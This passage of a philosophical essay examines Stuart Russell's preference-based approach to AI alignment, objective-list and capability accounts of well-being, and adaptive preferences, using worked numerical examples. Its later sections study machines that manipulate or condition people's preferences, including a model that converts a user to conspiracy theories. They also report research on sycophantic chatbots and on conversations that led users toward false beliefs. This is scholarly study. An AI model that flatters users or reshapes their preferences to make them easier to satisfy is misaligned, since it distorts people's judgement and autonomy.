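Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone of it, and that building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who disagreed. In *The alignment problem's problem* (2023), Gus Skorburg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reply that he dismisses idealised preferences too quickly.

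### Russell's replies

Russell does not seem to have answered Gabriel or Tasioulas directly. He spoke at Tasioulas's institute in February 2025, but Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025) records no reply to Tasioulas. Russell does answer related criticisms in *Human Compatible* and in an exchange with Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine.

Gardels argued in *Human-Compatible AI* that humanity shares no single set of values with which to align machines. Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field thinks otherwise, and pointed to a passage in his book explaining that he uses "value" in the technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". This clears up a misunderstanding but does not answer the objective-list objection, which is that something can be desirable to a person without being good for them. That objection does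 not require machines to have a moral code.

Russell also warns that putting values into a machine is dangerous, because values are hard to get right and mistakes could be catastrophic. That is a good argument against giving a machine a fixed list of values. But a machine that pursued well-being could be uncertain about what well-being consists of and defer to people, just as Russell's machines do.

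The hotel booking shows how. Let the range from −40 to +60 now stand for the booking's effect on Harriet's well-being, and suppose that she judges correctly whether it would be good for her with probability p. The good bookings, 60 per cent of cases, still average +30, and the bad ones average −20. If Robbie proposes the booking, Harriet accepts a good one with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so proposing is worth

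0.6 × 30 × p − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − p) = 26p − 8

Booking at once is worth 10, as before. Proposing is better whenever p is above 18/26, or about 0.69. If Harriet is right 90 per cent of the time, proposing is worth 15.4. So uncertainty and deference do not by themselves favour preferences over well-being. In Cheng's summary of the 2025 talk, Russell's machines act in people's best interests without knowing what those interests are, which would describe a machine that aims at either preferences or well-being.

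Russell's machines are also uncertain only about what people prefer. His first principle stipulates that machines should serve those preferences, which is the point in dispute.

Russell's third principle gives him a better argument. Behaviour is evidence of what people want, but it is much weaker evidence that friendship is good for someone who does not want it. A machine that pursued well-being could draw on medical research and on surveys about what makes life go well. Its designers would still have to decide what belonged on the list of goods, and Gabriel accepts that data about people's behaviour and beliefs cannot settle what ought to be done. Russell's view has the same limitation, since no observation could show that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well.

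Russell's remaining reply is that machines could accommodate diversity by learning a separate model of each person's preferences, much as Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. He told Gardels that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would respect communitarian values in a decision that affected only communitarians, and individualist values in one that affected only individualists. This should reassure anyone who fears a single way of life being imposed on everyone. But learning what each person wants does not establish that getting it is good for them. An objective list also leaves room for diversity, since there are many kinds of friendship and achievement.

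The proposal is easier to defend as a way to avoid disaster. Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which aims to avoid unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the best values. Russell says he just wants machines to bring him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race, and for that purpose it hardly matters if they occasionally misjudge what is good for someone like the grass-counter. But his first principle goes beyond safety, since it requires machines to satisfy preferences as fully as possible.

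### Paternalism

The formula for Harriet also shows how an objective list could lead to paternalism. The grass-counter turns down much of what is on the list, so by that standard he is a poor judge of his own good. If p is 0.5, proposing is worth only 5, and the machine will act without asking. Russell's machines may also override people who choose erratically, but only when the choices fail to serve the person's own preferences. The grass-counter's choices do serve his preferences, so Russell's machine would leave him alone or help him count.

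Gabriel's list includes autonomy, which would give a machine a reason not to interfere. But autonomy would be one good among several, and a large enough gain in health could outweigh it.

An objective-list theorist can also separate what is good for someone from what others may do about it. Harsanyi makes a similar distinction. He would allow coercion to prevent self-harm only if the damage would be utterly intolerable or seriously affect innocent bystanders. But he thinks people are generally free to withhold help. For example, nobody has to buy an alcoholic another drink. A machine that followed this rule and used an objective list might refuse to help the man count grass, but it would not stop him. Even a refusal could put heavy pressure on someone who depended on the machine for most things.

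Harsanyi's more basic complaint is that it is morally unacceptable to expect a competent adult to live by other people's values. He also finds it hard to imagine what an argument for the superiority of those values would look like. The comparison between the grass-counter and his sister is one such argument. It depends on a judgement about the two lives that not everyone will share, which is a good reason not to force its conclusion on the grass-counter, even if it is correct.

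### Sadism, envy and the right to life

Both Harsanyi and Russell refuse to count some preferences. In the 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, even when they survive full information and careful thought. In his slides, Russell proposes to "zero out" such preferences, giving sadism, pride and envy as examples.

Russell's formula for Alice's utility, w_A + C × w_B, shows why. Suppose that Alice hates Bob, so that C, her concern for his well-being, is −2, and that Bob cares only about himself. The total is

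(w_A − 2w_B) + w_B = w_A − w_B

A machine maximising this total would make Bob miserable even if Alice gained nothing else from it. Setting C to zero gives w_A + w_B, so Bob's well-being counts in full again. But if Alice loved Bob and C were 0.5, Russell's rule would leave C unchanged. Nothing in the preferences themselves explains why the rule keeps kindness but removes malice.

Harsanyi argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards Alice cannot oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob. This claim about what people owe one another is consistent with preference autonomy, because Harsanyi can accept that hurting Bob would be good for Alice and still refuse to count it. He admitted that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. By 1992 he wanted to exclude all preferences about other people's lives from the social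 total. That would exclude malicious preferences without singling them out, but it would also exclude kind ones.

Russell is more tentative in print. In *Human Compatible* he says only that machines may need to treat people differently if those people want others to suffer, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems.

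Russell was firmer with Gardels. If someone's religious belief requires killing another person for no other good reason, he said, the victim's right to life always takes priority, which puts an upper limit on the weight such beliefs can have. But that limit doesn't always protect the victim if the machine adds up utilities. Suppose the victim loses a million units of utility by dying and each believer can gain at most one. More than a million believers could then outweigh the victim. Tasioulas makes the same point about Romans who enjoy watching lions eat Christians. To protect the victim every time, the machine would have to give the belief no weight or rule out the killing whatever the total.

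These exclusions require a moral standard that does not come from the preferences being judged, though they do not commit Russell to an objective list of what is good for a person. Someone has to choose that standard, which is hard to reconcile with his view that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to prefer.

### Capabilities and social roles

Gabriel's account of interests draws on the capability approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which bases welfare on people's ability to do the things that make up a flourishing life. This makes paternalism less likely. A machine that followed this account could make sure the grass-counter was able to see friends and a doctor, but let him stay in the field if he chose to.

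Russell's approach leads to something similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reports that a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which give the person more options. But in his model the options matter because the person might want to use them. Once the robot was sure that the man would never want friends, it would have no reason to keep that option open for him, whereas the capability approach would still give it one.

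*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. For the grass-counter, that might mean ordering his notebooks and mentioning that he has missed a medical appointment. The designers would not need a complete theory of well-being, but the people negotiating the norms would still have to decide how far an assistant should press a client who does not care about his health.

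## Preferences adapted to hardship or shaped by machines

The grass-counter chose to count even though he could have had friends and interesting work. Other people want little because they have never had the chance of more. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has lowered or reshaped it to fit poor or unjust circumstances. Such preferences are a problem for Russell because a machine that satisfies them may help keep people deprived.

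### Wanting less after having less

The political theorist Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's taste changes without his choosing or noticing it, because the grapes are out of reach. Elster was less suspicious of deliberate changes, as when a pianist who will never be good enough for the concert hall sets out to enjoy teaching. His objection to utilitarianism was that if the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian has no reason to think he loses anything by going without them.

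Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, Sen writes that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than those from more fortunate backgrounds. A government that measured welfare by satisfaction would therefore think such people better off than they are. Martha Nussbaum gave examples from India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a desert village without reliable clean water, she met malnourished women who had apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to see these as something they could protest. They then began to demand better services.

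Gabriel uses Sen's point to object to machines that follow preferences, because their data would reflect "entrenched discrimination". The damage could spread when a machine serves many people. For example, if it gave the only available school place to whoever wanted it most, the place would tend to go to a child whose family had always expected one.

### In defence of modest wants

Adapting preferences to circumstances is often sensible. A runner with bad knees may take up swimming and come to prefer it, and few people would call this preference defective. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He proposed using a person's own appraisal of these preferences to separate the good ones from the bad.

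In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to treating deprived people as if hardship had damaged their ability to choose. A woman who eats last and gets the least food may want food as much as anyone, but need her husband's goodwill more than a full meal. Calling her preferences defective would be wrong and insulting. Khader still distrusts preferences that people form in bad conditions, that work against their basic flourishing, and that they would probably give up if conditions improved. She wants outsiders to identify these preferences by talking with the people who hold them.

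Russell's broad notion of preference works well for the case of the woman who eats last. Her behaviour at meals shows only what she chooses from a few bad options. If she ranked whole futures, she would probably put one in which everyone has enough to eat near the top. A machine that took account of her circumstances could infer this and look for ways to get the family more food. It is harder to know what the machine should do when hardship has changed the ranking itself.

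### Three policies for Rosa

Suppose that Rosa's family refused to send her to school, and that as an adult she has no wish to go. A machine that runs public services in her town has three options. It can leave things as they are. It can offer her schooling, which would start quarrels at home and which she would probably end up accepting. Or it can condition her, through years of carefully chosen messages, to be delighted with the life she has. The scores are invented:

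| Policy | Score by her present preferences | Her satisfaction later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offer of schooling | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Conditioning | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A machine that serves Rosa's present preferences leaves her without an education, and one that maximises her later satisfaction conditions her. Neither offers her schooling, which many people would consider the best of the three options. Averaging the two columns produces a three-way tie. Giving the present more weight selects no change, and giving the future more weight selects conditioning.

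If schooling instead led to a later satisfaction of 3.5, its average would be 2.25 and it would rank first. But a more effective kind of conditioning, with a later satisfaction of 5, would then rank above it with an average of 2.5.

### Harsanyi's rule

Harsanyi would not let the machine condition Rosa. In his theory, a person's utility depends on how well their current life and the future they can reasonably expect satisfy their present informed preferences. Past and future preferences do not count. He thought this avoided difficulties the philosopher Richard Brandt had raised about desires that change over time. Rosa's later satisfaction therefore matters only as far as she cares about it now. If she understands that conditioning would make her happy and still scores it 0, it stays at the bottom of the ranking.

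The choice between schooling and no change then depends on what Rosa would want if she were informed. Harsanyi discusses a similar example from the philosopher James Griffin, in which someone dislikes caviar but would love it after training their palate. According to Harsanyi, this person's informed preference is to eat caviar with a trained palate, not an untrained one. Likewise, Rosa may dislike the thought of lessons but prefer a future with an education once she understood what it would add to her life. In that case, schooling is the better choice under Harsanyi's rule. She might also change her mind after learning a simple fact, for example that the school takes adults when she had thought it took only children.

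But an adaptive preference does not have to rest on a factual mistake. Rosa may know what schools teach and what educated women earn, and still feel that school is not for people like her. Gabriel writes that deprived people may mistakenly believe they are not entitled to hope for more than they have. That is a belief about what they deserve, and facts about schools may not change it.

Rosa's desire may also simply have faded. Harsanyi says that satisfying results strengthen the drive to act in a certain way and frustrating results weaken it. He thinks this usually benefits people because they repeat what works. However, a girl whose parents punish her whenever she asks to go to school may learn to stop wanting to go. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on self-deception, which might include the fox's, but Rosa is not deceiving herself. If she would still rank no change first when fully informed,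 his rule favors leaving her situation unchanged.

The experience of the women Nussbaum met suggests that such preferences can be less fixed than they look. But the programme seems to have given them a sense of what they could demand, as well as information.

### Russell on changing preferences

Russell's slides list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the complications of dealing with real people, and he discusses them further in *If We Succeed*. He suggests there that people acquire preferences partly as his machines do, by absorbing the preferences that would explain the behaviour of those around them. He thinks this helps cultures stay distinct. It could also pass adaptive preferences from one generation to the next. A girl who grows up among women who never went to school may conclude that women do not value schooling, although none of them had a choice. A machine that inferred the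 women's preferences from their behaviour, without accounting for their lack of choice, would make the same mistake.

Because preferences change, Russell asks whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. He also warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already make people comply with those in power. He finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally change their own preferences, since their future self would then be less likely to carry out their present wishes. But babies have to acquire adult preferences, so machines cannot aim to prevent all change.

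Russell presents these as open research problems. His results on deference do not solve them, because they assume that the person's preferences stay the same. In the hotel example, Robbie does best by proposing the booking, which is worth 18 on average. If Robbie could first talk Harriet into valuing every booking 40 points more, the values would run from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and she would have no reason to veto any of them. Robbie would have a strong reason to do this if its objective were to satisfy whatever she prefers later, but would gain nothing by it if its objective were to satisfy the preferences she started with. Russell's three principles do not specify which objective Robbie should have.

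*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of *Human Compatible*, discusses the worry that people may want things that are morally wrong. It reports Russell's answer that the machines' behaviour will improve as people's ideas improve. The machine would then help Rosa get an education once she wanted one, but Russell's answer gives it no reason to help her start wanting one.

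Near the end of *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses what people's preferences should be. He fears that people who rely on machines for everything will lose their abilities, and he thinks the remedy is probably cultural. People would have to learn to value autonomy and competence over dependence and self-indulgence, and machines might help them do so. In the 2022 essay, he repeats the worry that humanity could become "a race of lotus eaters". He writes that machines might offer to stand back, but that people may design them to be a little too helpful.

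This is hard to reconcile with the principle of preference autonomy, which Russell endorses. He could reply that most people already want to be more self-reliant than they are, so the change would serve their own deeper preferences. But lotus eaters are content, so if their lives are going badly, the reason must be something other than unsatisfied preferences.

### Formal rules for changing preferences

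Russell later co-wrote a formal study of the problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024). In its model, the score of each outcome depends on the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can change. In the main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a machine that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each step by his preferences at the time, will convert him.

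This rule can even override a preference that never changes. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Being influenced raises those scores to 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, but the machine keeps influencing them because constant influence yields 20 at almost every step, while never influencing them yields only 5.

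A machine that counts only the preferences a person starts with can also serve that person badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Such a machine will make him a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he becomes.

They compare eight rules in all. The table applies each to Rosa, assuming that her preferences would stay the same without the machine and that she lives with the result for a long time.

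| Preferences that count | Policy for Rosa |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment, added up over time | Conditioning |
| Those she ends up with | Conditioning |
| Those she starts with | No change |
| Those she would have had at each moment without the machine | No change |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the machine does not alter how they develop | No change |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | No change |
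| A single set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | No change |

Only the seventh rule could lead to schooling, and it requires someone to decide which preferences are correct. The designers could choose the preferences Rosa would have if she were educated. But a conditioned Rosa would be at least as pleased with her life, so satisfaction cannot be what makes the educated Rosa the better judge.

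Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the machine's influence in their own examples can seem desirable if the same numbers are paired with a different story. They conclude that each rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no definitive standard. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

Russell could reply, though he does not seem to have done so, that preferences as he defines them rank complete futures, which include how a person came to want what they want. Rosa can therefore rank a future in which a teacher changes her mind above one in which a machine conditions her, and her score of 0 for conditioning may express this ranking. If the machine serves her present preferences, this gives her good protection against future manipulation, but it does not address the upbringing that shaped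 those preferences.

### Limiting a machine's influence

Another approach is to accept that machines will change people and limit how they do it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a machine should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, which they take to include both satisfied preferences and objective goods. It would have to do so under five constraints:

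- It should not create lasting conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should be able to endorse the result afterwards.
- It should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The second constraint would not protect Rosa from conditioning, because she would endorse the result. The fourth would keep the machine from adding to any factual errors she has about school, but it does not apply to moral beliefs, such as her sense that she deserves no more.

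The third looks more promising. It limits how far the person's preferences can be from those they would have had under some baseline. Suppose that the limit is 4 and that schooling and conditioning would each move Rosa's preferences by 6, in different directions. If the baseline is no intervention, the constraint rules out both. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline in education. Schooling would then count as little or no change, while conditioning would still exceed the limit.

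So the choice of baseline decides Rosa's case, and someone who chooses a tutor as the baseline already thinks that education is a good way to change a person. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that designers must make further value judgements about which changes are improvements.

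### Do people approve of chatbots that serve them badly?

Chatbots already influence people on a large scale, and some research suggests that users may not recognise when that influence is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

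The researchers judged the harm by an outside standard, since they did not show that participants came to regret the advice. A preference theorist could reply that some participants had good reason not to make peace. Much of the harm may also fall on the other person in the conflict, so the experiments' evidence that flattery can make people treat others worse is stronger than their evidence that it makes people's own lives worse.

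A study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude comes closer to using the users' own standards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for chats that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that did not reflect their values, or act against those values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations.

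The researchers also examined more than 500,000 chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Chats with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher approval rate than average. But the rate was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and then said things like "it wasn't me".

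A preference theorist can accept regret as evidence of harm because it comes from the person's own point of view. But the comparison is partly circular because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases, which makes low ratings unsurprising. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers.

Companies that train chatbots on such ratings could reinforce the problem. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful responses. They then selected answers with a preference model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. But the selection did not substantially change the share of harmful answers.

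Users who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, rated the chats more highly than average, and most still held the beliefs. A test based on regret would miss these cases, but an informed-desire theorist can still count many of them as harmful, because the users would probably not have wanted to end relationships or confront imagined enemies if they had known the truth.

Rosa's conditioning would be harder to detect, since it might leave her with neither regret nor a false belief. The closest category in the study is a lasting change in someone's value judgements, and Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of it among the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that it may still have happened, because their method relies on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation.
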